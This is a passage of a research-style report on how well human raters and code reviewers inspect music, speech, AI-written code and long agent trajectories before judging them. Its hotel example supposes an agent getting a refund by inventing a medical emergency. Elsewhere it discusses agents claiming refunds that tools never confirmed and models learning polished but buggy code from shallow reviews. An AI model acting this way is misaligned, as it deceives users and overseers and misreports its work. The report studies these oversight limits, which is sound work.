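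Music Arena also publishes a regularly updated dataset of users' preferences. Researchers could use the listening logs to test whether listeners adapt to difficulty. If listeners do adapt, they should listen longer before declaring a tie than before choosing a clear winner. Researchers would need to analyze "both are bad" votes separately, because a user may need very little time to reject two terrible tracks.

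Developers still rely on similar votes to compare song generators. A different website, Artificial Analysis Music Arena, ranks them by blind choices between two tracks, according to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026). The site brings the tracks to a similar loudness and removes information about who made them. These steps help prevent loudness or a familiar brand from swaying votes, but they don't make raters listen for longer.

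### How much of the verdict the opening predicts

Ma and colleagues also trained a reward model on human judgments of music and tested how well it predicted people's choices when it was given different amounts of audio. The table shows how often it correctly predicted which clip people chose for musicality in CMI-Pref and which they chose overall in Music Arena.

| Length of clips | CMI-Pref, first 10 seconds | CMI-Pref, first 120 seconds | Music Arena, first 10 seconds | Music Arena, first 120 seconds |
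|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 seconds | 77.6% | 77.6% | 72.3% | 75.6% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 71.4% | 76.6% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 87.7% | 90.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% |
| Over 2 minutes | 76.0% | 73.7% | 59.5% | 67.3% |

Over all 500 CMI-Pref pairs, the first ten seconds predicted musicality choices about as well as the first two minutes (77.6% against 78.1%). This could mean that annotators decided from the opening, or that they heard everything and the opening was typical of the rest. The longer excerpt helped somewhat more with choices about which piece followed the prompt, raising accuracy from 71% to 74%.

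In Music Arena, the longer excerpt helped a lot for clips of more than a minute. Its users may have listened longer than the CMI-Pref annotators, or later parts of the songs may have influenced them more. But two minutes of audio can also show that one track ended early, which the user in the published log held against the losing clip. Comparing the model's predictions with the listening logs could help distinguish between these explanations.

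This reward model receives only the first two minutes of a song. If an annotator rejects a song because it deteriorates at two and a half minutes, training can only attribute the rejection to something earlier in the song. The model might then learn to penalize a good introduction. Even if annotators listened more thoroughly, the problem would remain unless the reward model also received the whole song.

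### MusicRL and 20-second clips

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained a music generator on human choices between clips. They collected 300,000 comparisons from users of a Google website that produced two 20-second clips for each prompt. Users could award a trophy to the clip they liked better, and were given no instructions on how to judge. The researchers kept only the choices of users who had listened to both clips, but this doesn't show how much of each clip those users heard.

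The reward model predicted 60% of the users' choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When members of the research team judged 156 of the pairs themselves, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. Reward models trained on only three to five seconds of each clip still reached 56%, so they achieved more than half of the first model's gain over guessing. As with CMI-Pref, users may have decided early, or the clips may have stayed much the same throughout.

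Training on these choices improved the music. Experienced listeners preferred the new model to the original in 74% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie. An automatic estimate of sound quality rose from 3.5 to 4 out of 5, but an automatic measure of how well the music matched the prompt fell from 0.58 to 0.55. The users had written or picked the prompts themselves, so they knew what they had asked for, but they probably cared more about how the music sounded than whether it matched the prompt. The automatic measure of the match may also be poor.

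The trained model produced 30-second clips, longer than anything the users had judged. Cideron and colleagues had the reward model score the first 20 seconds and the last 20 seconds separately, then averaged the scores. The reward model therefore never processed the first and last ten seconds of a clip together. A piece that drifted into another style could score well as long as each excerpt sounded good.

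### The same words, read and heard

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) required raters to play each audio clip to the end once, then let them replay it as often as they liked. The clips were chatbot responses read aloud by a synthetic voice, two for each of 100 prompts from an existing dataset of conversations. One group rated the clips from 1 to 100, and another rated the same responses as text. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 94 participants and about nine ratings for each response in each format.

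| | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater (intraclass correlation) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine raters | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Average time per comparison | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Increase in rating for a response one standard deviation longer | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Average gap between ratings when a rater named a winner | 28 points | 42 points |

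The differences in reliability could easily be due to chance. In both forms, one person's rating was a poor guide to what others thought and the average of nine ratings was a fairly good one, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Rating speech took much longer, partly because listeners also had to rate the sound quality, but the two groups found their tasks about equally difficult.

Longer responses got higher ratings in both forms, but length mattered less in speech. The difference of 1.5 points was only just statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 3.02). Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners are less likely to take length as a sign of quality because they can't see at a glance how long a response is.

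Raters also favored whichever response came second, by about 2.6 points. This recency effect was no stronger for speech than for text, probably because the researchers also showed the texts one after the other. Developers can show two texts side by side, but playing two clips at once would be useless. Listeners went back to the first clip in 23% of comparisons. Randomizing the order stops the effect from favoring one model on average, but the effect still adds noise to individual choices.

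Full playback doesn't guarantee attention either. The attention check paired a coherent response with an obviously nonsensical one, and 7 of 53 listeners preferred the nonsense, compared with 5 of 53 readers. A playback log would have recorded full coverage for all seven listeners, though some of them may have misread the scale.

### When readers and listeners pick different winners

Broukhim and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group to find its preferred response to each prompt. Readers and listeners preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what would be expected by chance. Some of these prompts were near-ties, where a small change in the ratings would reverse the preference. Agreement was higher among prompts on which both groups had a clear favorite.

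Two groups of nine readers would also disagree on some prompts, just because each average contains noise. A rough calculation shows how often. If the form of presentation made no difference, and the gap between two responses were as reliable as the ratings themselves, the groups would pick the same winner in a share of prompts equal to

1/2 + arcsin(√(0.81 × 0.74)) / π ≈ 78%

This assumes the ratings follow a normal distribution. The gaps may be less reliable than the ratings, because two answers to the same question tend to be similar. If the gaps' reliability were 0.3, the expected agreement would fall to 60%, which with 100 prompts is hard to distinguish from 53%.

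The count of 53 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Broukhim and colleagues also ran a direct statistical test, which is more convincing. They compared a model in which hearing the responses shifted preferences equally for all prompts with one in which the shift could vary between prompts. The second model fitted the ratings much better. Speech moved preferences towards one response on some prompts and towards the other on the rest, but didn't favor either side overall.

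Context seems to matter. For the 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, readers and listeners picked different winners in 68% of cases, compared with 35% for self-contained prompts. Both groups had read the earlier conversation as text, so the listeners had to connect something they had read with something they heard. Broukhim and colleagues also found that listeners used words such as "user" and "help" more often in their explanations, while readers more often mentioned "detail".

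None of this shows whether readers or listeners judged better, because there was no trusted answer to compare them with. Readers could go back to a date or a number more easily, but they didn't have to read to the end. Listeners had to play the whole recording, but they could lose track of a detail as it continued. The two groups therefore differed in both the form of the response and how much of it they had to take in. A third group that could stop the recordings at will would help separate these effects.

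Whether a developer should use the readers' or the listeners' ratings also depends on the product. The chatbots wrote these responses to be read, and a long list that is easy to scan on a screen may be tedious to hear. That is a fault in a voice assistant, so the listeners' ratings are more relevant there. But the form of presentation shouldn't affect whether raters judge a medical answer to be correct, and if readers and listeners disagree about that, at least one group must be wrong. Developers who convert text comparisons into speech and keep the original labels assume that readers and listeners want the same thing.

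The voice also affects how listeners choose. Listeners named a winner on smaller differences in rating than readers did, and in a follow-up on 30 of the prompts, a more expressive voice closed about 61% of this gap. That voice also came from different software and spoke faster, so expressiveness may not be the only cause.

### Podcasts and other long recordings

CMI-Pref and Music Arena include songs of several minutes, but none of these studies asked people to compare podcasts, lectures or audiobooks. An earlier review, *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025), searched the literature in March 2025 and found 30 works that applied preference learning to audio. None investigated how the length of a recording affects preferences. The closest result came from judgments of emotion in speech, where people agreed more about five-second segments than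 about one- or three-second ones.

That result is little help with a half-hour podcast. A rater who gave each of two episodes the CMI-Pref average of 22.8 seconds would hear just over 1% of each. Raters would probably spend longer on a podcast than on a song, but they would also have more to remember. If a speaker gives one date for an event in the fifth minute and a different date in the twenty-fifth, a rater who samples a minute here and there will probably miss the contradiction. Requiring raters to play both episodes in full would take an hour per comparison, and some still wouldn't pay attention.

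## Can reviewers still read the code that models write?

Code stays on the screen, unlike a song or a video, so a reviewer can reread any line, and a misplaced minus sign is as visible as any other character. But a program's quality depends mostly on what it does, which the reviewer has to work out from the text.

Developers usually propose a change to a program as a *pull request*, a page that shows the added and deleted lines. A colleague reviews it, then either approves it for merging into the product or asks for corrections. A thorough reviewer reads the change, knows the code around it, runs the program and thinks of inputs that might break it. Suppose a model adds this line to an online shop:

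total = price − discount

The line looks right, but a file outside the change may store discounts as percentages. The shop would then charge $40 instead of $45 for a $50 item with a 10% discount. A reviewer who ran the shop's code would see a plausible price and have to do the arithmetic to notice the error. Even if the shop stores discounts in dollars, a $20 voucher on a $15 item gives a negative total, which the reviewer will see only if they think to test such a case.

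Reviewers can usually open every file, so most bugs they miss come from a lack of time or understanding. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that understanding the reasons for a change and its effects remains reviewers' main challenge. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *BigCodeArena* that people who don't run code often misjudge whether it is correct.

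### Code review before AI

Formal code review began as a slow process. In the inspections Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, a trained moderator led a small team through the code with a written checklist, and the code could not move on until the team had verified every correction. According to Kamalı and colleagues, Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. Votta later found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone rather than in the meeting. Companies gradually replaced the meeting with lighter review on a web page, which usually took between a few hours and a day.

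Votta's result was a reason to drop the meeting, but not the solitary reading before it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later research, which found that reviewers' workload and their success at finding defects depend on how large a change is, how widely its edits are scattered and how the author presents it. Breaking up large changes became standard advice.

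When AI agents write the code, larger changes still tend to get more reviews and comments. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.6 across 33,707 pull requests by coding agents. Developers merged 28.3% of the pull requests within a minute, and these had a median of 68 changed lines. Nobody can check 68 lines carefully in a minute, but the person running the agent may have read them before opening the pull request. Nearly all of these instant merges involved OpenAI's Codex, so they probably reflect how people used Codex more than how they treat AI-written code in general.

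### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
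| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell, almost entirely because the share with human comments fell. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra pull requests were approved quickly or went to AI reviewers.

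A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code. A good change may need no comment, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems. The company also chose to send more changes through AI review and automatic approval, so the decline in human review was partly a policy choice, not only a sign that people couldn't keep up.

Reviewers did not review AI-written code less closely than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the order to double output, changes with the company's "created by AI" label were about as likely as others to receive human review, and they got about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, but that time includes waiting for replies, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

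The trend elsewhere is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues studied public projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, they found, the share of merged agent-written changes without any human review fell from over 50% towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written changes. But the comparison between agents and people depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author checking their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor.

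### What a revert rate can reveal

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier pull request, fell slightly. That share might have risen if careless approval had let in a lot of bad code. Reverts per developer did increase, by an estimated factor of 1.4, but all pull requests per developer increased by a factor of 1.8.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the extra changes had often broken the product immediately, developers would have reverted many more of them. But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. A security hole may therefore remain for years because nobody knows about it, and developers may keep code that works but is hard to maintain.

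Developers fix many bugs instead of reverting the change that caused them. Bug fixes per developer rose by an estimated factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. He et al. couldn't tell whether developers were fixing new bugs or clearing a backlog of old ones. They checked what developers submitted in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, and found that bug fixes in the same repository were no more likely than new features. This is weak reassurance, because the check doesn't link a fix to the code it repairs and misses fixes by other developers.

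Rapid growth also lowers the measured rate when problems take time to surface. The company's output grew by roughly 9% a month. Suppose developers eventually revert 2% of changes. If they do so one month after merging, reverts will make up about 1.8% of the current month's pull requests. If they do so after six months, reverts will make up only about 1.2%, although the code is no better.

A steady revert rate also does not show why less human review did no visible harm. AI reviewers and tests may have caught what people used to catch, or the models may have written better code. Human reviewers may also have rarely caught the bugs that lead to reverts.

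### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and received survey responses from 2,590 others in July and August 2026. They asked survey respondents how often they had certain experiences when reviewing, and whether these had become more or less common since developers began writing code with AI.

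| Experience | At least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Spent extra time understanding a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

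Several of these problems make the others worse. A large change takes longer to read, and pressure to finish leaves less time to read it. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A reviewer who doesn't understand a change can normally ask the author, but this doesn't help if the author let an AI write it and never worked out why the AI wrote it that way.

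The figure for subtly incorrect code should be read differently from the others, because respondents could report only the errors they had noticed. If reviews become shallower, reviewers could report fewer subtle errors even as more get through. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realized only after merging it. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have needed to know how other parts of the program used the changed code.

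Some problems did not get worse. Of the respondents, 47% said they saw descriptions that left out needed context less often, and 20% said they saw them more often. AI tools write longer descriptions, which may explain the improvement. There was no significant change in how often code broke the team's conventions.

These are self-reports from one company, and only about 9% of the developers contacted responded. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question about how their work had changed. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, and respondents had to compare their current work with their memory of past work. The survey is therefore better evidence that many reviewers feel unable to inspect changes properly than it is of how many bugs they miss. The typical respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, but this total doesn't show how long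 they spent on each change.

### Why polished code may get less scrutiny

Agarwal and colleagues looked for explanations in what programmers write about code review. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, narrowed them down to relevant material from 2025 and 2026, and had AI models label passages in a sample of 3,100. The researchers used the labels to build a theory of how AI coding affects review.

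One part of the theory is that when reviewers have more changes to read, they read each one less closely, and fatigue makes them less willing to do the job well. Another is that AI-written code tends to be tidy and follow familiar patterns, which reviewers may take as a sign that it works. One programmer complained that "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". A third is that no person may have had a reason for writing the code a particular way, so the reviewer has to guess its purpose before judging whether it achieves it.

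Under the theory, reviewers who distrust AI may instead read its code more closely than a colleague's and find more errors. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the team. Shallow review could also make later reviews shallower, since developers learn a codebase partly by reviewing changes to it, and those who skim will understand less of the surrounding code next time.

Agarwal and colleagues present these as hypotheses. The documents contain opinions, some from companies selling review tools, and AI may have written some of them. Thousands of people repeating a claim doesn't show how strong the effect is. Still, the hypothesis about appearance matters for preference learning, because if polish makes raters check less, training on their choices could reward polish even when the code is wrong.

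### How people compare code for training and evaluation

A code reviewer decides whether a change should go into a product, while a preference rater chooses between two pieces of code. Projects vary widely in how much code raters judge and whether they run it.

For short pieces of code, *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that offered programmers two completions while they worked and collected over 11,000 of their choices. Programmers know their own code well, which helps them judge the suggestions, but they also want to get on with their work. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses these choices only when the programmer accepted the second suggestion, because someone who took the first may never have looked at the other. This filter makes it more likely that the programmer saw both suggestions, but not that they checked whether either worked.

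Short snippets also suit questions about style. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,944 pairs that differ in commenting, complexity, modularity or readability. Raters can judge most of these qualities just by reading the code.

Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena, a website that runs the code from two models and lets users try the results before voting. In one example, two programs for a photo gallery both looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a working, attractive page. The main dataset contains 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code ran.

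Users spent little time with the running programs. Of 5,557 recorded sessions, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute is enough for little more than a few clicks, though these times exclude any spent reading the code.

Two experienced programmers then repeated the comparisons behind 470 of the votes, running all the code and taking up to ten minutes on each. Their verdicts matched the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and matched each other 83.2% of the time. The original users did about as well as another expert at judging the differences these experts could find. The agreement rates don't account for anything everyone missed, such as bugs that appear only with unusual inputs.

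Reviewers have even less chance of reading the code in larger programs. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) released comparisons from Arena, where users request a website, try two versions and vote. Their full dataset has 6,858 pairs from July 2026, and the median website has 1,540 lines of code in 14 files. Users voted a median of 188 seconds after the models finished. Reading the code for two websites of that length would take 51 minutes at one line per second, which is much too fast for careful review.

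The users must have judged almost entirely by what the websites did. The 188 seconds may also overstate how long people usually take, because Chi and colleagues dropped votes made in under one minute or over ten. They also removed ties and websites that failed to build. The remaining votes are a good record of which working website people liked better after a few minutes. A user could notice an ugly layout or a broken button, but would have little chance of noticing that the site stored passwords insecurely.

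Some code preference data is produced without human raters. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) builds its preference pairs from the APPS collection of programming problems, using tests for correctness, a code checker for style, instruction counts for speed and token counts for brevity. Fatigue doesn't affect these measures, but each covers only what it was designed to measure. The code comparisons that leading developers buy from vendors may differ from the ones in these public projects.

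### When the reward model reads what the rater did not

Arena's users vote on running websites, but a reward model often receives the source code instead. It then has to predict the users' choices from text they probably never read. To test what difference this makes, Chi and colleagues trained one reward model on source code and another on recordings of a program using the websites, then used each to train the same small language model, Qwen-3.5-9B.

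In this experiment, the program that made the recordings clicked and typed at random. Even so, the model trained with these recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained with code-based scores, and its websites built successfully 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the other model. Reward models that take code as input are known to favor length, and using recordings seems to have avoided some of that bias.

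The result fits Lang and Forré's proposal to train a reward model on exactly what the rater saw, although a recording of random clicks is only a rough substitute for a user's visit. The result comes from one training run per method with a small model, and both methods included separate penalties for failed builds. It also addresses only the mismatch between what raters saw and what the reward model was given; neither reward model could learn to penalize insecure password storage from the ratings of people who never looked for it.

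### How much code review says about preference rating

Evidence from code review is most relevant when raters have to judge code by reading it. Professional reviewers often know the codebase, can question the author and may have to deal with the consequences of a bad change. If many of them still feel their reviews are too shallow, a contractor who knows the code less well is unlikely to inspect a similar change more thoroughly in the same time.

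Raters work under different pressures, though. A company's reviewers have colleagues waiting and their own code to write, while a rater may have an hour set aside for one comparison, or only a few minutes. The doubling of pull requests at one company isn't evidence of how much time raters have. Raters also often compare new, self-contained programs, with no older code to understand, and they need to find only enough flaws to choose the better one. If both programs have the same security hole, missing it doesn't change which one the rater should choose.

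A reviewer who approves a bad change lets one bug into one product, where tests or users may expose it later. But if raters consistently miss a type of bug, a model can learn to produce it in many products. A stable revert rate therefore gives little reassurance about preference data, which has no comparable step where users report a bad choice and someone reverses it.

None of these studies measured the share of bugs that raters notice. That share can't be calculated from the reviewers' reports, and the votes on running websites mostly don't measure code reading.

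If a developer used merge decisions as training labels, treating merged code as good and rejected code as bad, code review would be direct evidence about training. In April 2026, people at He and colleagues' company approved about half of all pull requests without comment and did not review about a third. Many of the "good" labels would then show only that nobody had objected.

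## Can people judge what an AI agent did over a long task?

Besides writing programs, AI agents book travel, fill in web forms, edit files and run commands. Someone who sees only the end product learns little about how the agent produced it. The full record of a run, called its *trajectory*, contains the user's request, the agent's messages, every action it took and what each tool returned. For agents that work through a screen, it usually also includes a screenshot for each action. For agents that work in teams, it includes the instructions they gave one another.

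Raters can judge the final result, the steps, or both. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking. The result is fine if the booking is gone and the refund is on its way. The steps might show that the agent canceled someone else's booking and then restored it, or that it got the refund by inventing a medical emergency. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* that a correct final answer can hide flawed reasoning. If raters reward the canceled booking without reading the steps, training also makes the agent more likely to invent an emergency again.

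People agree fairly well about whether an agent succeeded. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students could watch a video replay of an agent's work on a phone or step through its screenshots, and pairs of students gave the same verdict on success 88.4% of the time. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports 89.2% to 98.6% agreement, depending on the agent, about whether computer-using agents had fully completed a task. An agent's steps seem harder to judge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an automated checker consistently matched human labels less well on process than on outcome, which the researchers attribute to process being more subjective.

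Annotators can also agree on a result and be wrong. In the same study, an expert rechecked 30 web runs that had passed as successful and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. This mistake is plain once someone points it out, but it is easy to miss because it depends on one detail of one picture.

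All four failures of inspection can occur in a single long trajectory. The interface may hide what a tool returned, leaving the rater as uninformed as the one in Lang and colleagues' example of discarded error messages. The rater may have only minutes to read hundreds of steps. The decisive detail may be a few words in the corner of a screenshot. The work may also be specialized, so a rater can read every command in a database upgrade without knowing which one will lose data.

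Users who supervise agents have similar trouble. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found agents' records long and tedious to check, and missed small errors with large effects. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking their agents' work instead of reading all of it. It also cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on. These people supervised agents for their own purposes, so paid raters may behave differently.

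### An error that survived every check

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people find the step where each of 1,140 failed runs went wrong. Their main example is a 223-step run in which a team of agents planned a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for one traveler with a $1,200 budget.

At step 72, a search returned prices for several places to stay. TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, defines these as nightly rates, but the search result didn't give the unit. The lodging agent mistook them for the cost of the whole stay. It recorded one property at "$483 for 2 nights" at step 73 and another, which the team eventually chose, at "$317 for 2 nights" at step 74.

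Every later check used the wrong lodging total. The lodging agent subtracted $317 from the budget, and the planner divided what was left between food and activities. A verifier approved the budget, checked the lodging again after the transport changed, and kept the same figure. Near the end, the manager agent corrected a separate $100 mistake in the allowance for food and activities but did not correct the lodging total. The finished itinerary named the property without a price. Two nights at $317 each cost $634 and the flights cost $596, so the traveler would have spent $1,230 on lodging and flights alone.

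A rater who read only the itinerary would have had no lodging price to check. A rater who read the whole log would have seen a budget that several agents had worked on and a verifier had approved, which looks like evidence of care. To find the error, the rater would have had to go back to step 72, question the unit and look up the rule. This run might even have looked better than one in which the agents read the prices correctly and booked somewhere cheaper, because they seemed to have found a nicer place for the money.

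### Agreement on the cause of a failure

The 1,140 runs come from five benchmarks, which cover software repair, command-line work, travel planning, everyday services and websites. Zhang and colleagues used failures that arose in ordinary runs rather than planting errors. The runs averaged 156 recorded steps, and half of them continued for at least 48 steps after the step where the error began.

Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science annotated the runs. For each run, they named the responsible role, such as the planner or the lodging agent, and the *root step*, meaning the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. If a manager gives a wrong instruction and another agent follows it, the instruction is the root step. A verifier's failure to notice an existing error doesn't count as a root step.

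Annotators typically took 30 to 40 minutes per run, which was probably not enough to read everything. The middle third of the travel-planning runs by length had logs of 130,000 to 186,000 characters, or very roughly 22,000 to 31,000 words. Reading that much at 240 words a minute would take between an hour and a half and just over two hours. But much of a log is repeated or machine-readable text that a person can sensibly skip. Annotators also had AI-written summaries that described what happened in each part of the run without suggesting a cause.

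Two or three people independently annotated 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of annotations. The annotators agreed on the role in 66.1% of pairs and on the exact step in 40.3%.

| | All pairs (310) | Pairs that named the same role (205) | Pairs that named different roles (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| Within five steps | 50.3% | 67.3% | 17.1% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |
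| Median distance | 5 steps | 0 steps | 42 steps |

Agreement on the role is well above chance. Annotators picking roles at random, in the proportions of each benchmark's final labels, would have agreed about 30% of the time, assuming these 294 runs had the same mix of tasks as the full set. Chance agreement on one step out of 156 is close to zero, so the 40.3% agreement on the step is also well above chance. But when two people named different steps, the steps were rarely close together. Only 31 of those 185 pairs were within five steps of each other.

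Some of the disagreement may come from cases with no single right answer. In the lodging example, the final label is step 73, where the misreading first appears, but the price that put the plan over budget wasn't added until step 74. Two experts settled the disagreements, and a final review removed 60 of 1,200 runs because the cause remained ambiguous or the label was invalid or poorly supported.

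Agreement may also overstate how much annotators saw. If a summary left out the decisive step, two people who relied on it could both skip that part of the log and blame the same later symptom. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares labels with how the agent's own chance of success changed from step to step. A person with a software background read 40 trajectories without knowing how they had ended. They avoided marking errors in successful runs, but placed most labels where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or didn't change. This was only one annotator, and a step can introduce an error without immediately lowering the chance of success. Still, the result suggests that a careful reader can tell that a run failed but point to the wrong moment.

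Zhang and colleagues' annotators had an advantage over preference raters, because they knew that every run had failed and saw the benchmark's verdict. A rater comparing two runs first has to notice that something is wrong, and these labels don't measure how many would. But finding the root of a failure is harder than choosing the better run. One rater may blame the verifier for the overspent travel budget and another may blame the lodging agent, but both will reject the plan. The 40.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often raters choose correctly between runs. It matters more to developers who collect ratings of individual steps, because penalizing the wrong step could discourage something the agent did right.

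Zhang and colleagues do not isolate how much the length of a run contributes to the low agreement. They grouped the runs by length and tested six automatic methods for finding the root step. All six did worse in each longer group than in the shortest, but the pattern among the longer groups was uneven. The best method's accuracy rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. The groups also contain different mixes of tasks, and the benchmarks record steps at different levels of detail.

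That best method, which Zhang and colleagues designed, summarizes the log in segments, retrieves suspicious steps, and compares them with earlier instructions to identify the step where the error began. It found the exact step in 24.1% of the 1,140 runs, while the strongest of the other five methods found it in 13.2%. With a different underlying model, it reached 31.5% on a subset of 200 runs. On the 294 runs with more than one annotation, it matched a randomly chosen annotator about 23.5% of the time, much less often than annotators matched one another.

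### What the interface keeps closed

Which parts the interface opens by default also affects how much of a trajectory a rater sees. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) generated pairs of customer-service conversations for testing AI judges. In each pair, they instructed one agent to do better than the other on friendliness, clear communication or resolving the customer's problem. Six people from their company then compared 150 of these pairs, in two groups of three that took 75 pairs each.

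The annotation page showed both conversations, but annotators had to click to see the tool results inside them, the agent's tool list, the company policy and any knowledge base. The instructions told annotators that they wouldn't need this material for most pairs, warned that "it might hurt to think too much", and suggested spending about a minute on each pair.

A minute is very little time to judge some of these pairs. In the telecom tasks, the median conversation had 48 messages, so a typical pair had nearly 100. The telecom policy was 3,715 words long and would take more than 15 minutes to read. Keeping the policy closed by default is reasonable because it keeps the page usable, and a rater judging friendliness doesn't need it.

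The default matters more when the question is whether the agent resolved the customer's problem. Under the study's definition, if the policy forbids a request, refusing it counts as resolving it and quietly granting it does not. A rater who hasn't opened the policy can't reliably tell whether the agent resolved the request. Similarly, when an agent tells the customer a refund is on its way, the rater has to open the tool result to find out whether the tool confirmed the refund or returned an error. Tool errors occurred in 48% of the telecom runs.

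A majority of the three annotators picked the intended conversation in 90% of friendliness pairs, 68% of task-resolution pairs and 62% of clear-communication pairs. Closed tool results could explain part of the gap between friendliness and task resolution, but probably not the low figure for clear communication, since clarity is visible in the messages. Many of the intended labels were probably wrong, because an agent told to do badly doesn't always do worse. Even after Chang and colleagues used two AI judges to remove doubtful pairs, an automatic check of task success gave both conversations the same score in 82% of the task-resolution pairs.

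The annotators also disagreed with each other. All three made the same choice on 51% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35. Researchers could test how much the interface contributed by opening the tool results by default for half of the raters and comparing their choices with those of the other half. They could also log which documents raters opened.

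### The cost of an hour per comparison

The three experts in Zhou and colleagues' study took much longer, averaging 68 minutes per case. Each case contained an agent and two rival sets of plans and code for evaluating it, rather than two trajectories to compare. The instructions allotted 15 to 20 minutes to reviewing the agent, including its code and records of its runs, and 20 to 30 minutes to each set.

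The figure is therefore only a rough guide to how long an expert needs to compare two complicated pieces of agent work. Annotation in *LongRCA Bench* took 30 to 40 minutes per trajectory, which suggests a similar figure of 60 to 80 minutes for two.

Zhou and colleagues' experts agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, but the extra time may not be the reason. They preferred the same system in 79.5% of judgments. The other system wrote more than six times as much code on average, and the judging rules favored brevity, so the choice was probably easy in many cases.

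At 68 minutes each, 10,000 comparisons would take

10,000 × 68 / 60 ≈ 11,300 hours

That is more than five years of full-time work for one person. The table assumes that a qualified rater costs $50 an hour and that only one person judges each pair.

| Time per comparison | Basis | Hours for 10,000 comparisons | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Chang and colleagues' advice to annotators | 167 | $8,300 |
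| 68 minutes | Average in Zhou and colleagues' study | 11,333 | $567,000 |
| 70 minutes | Two trajectories at 35 minutes each, from Zhang and colleagues | 11,667 | $583,000 |

If each judgment took 68 minutes, collecting three per pair, as Chang and colleagues did, would raise the cost to $1.7 million, more than three times the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes. At 68 minutes each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have taken nearly 1.6 million hours.

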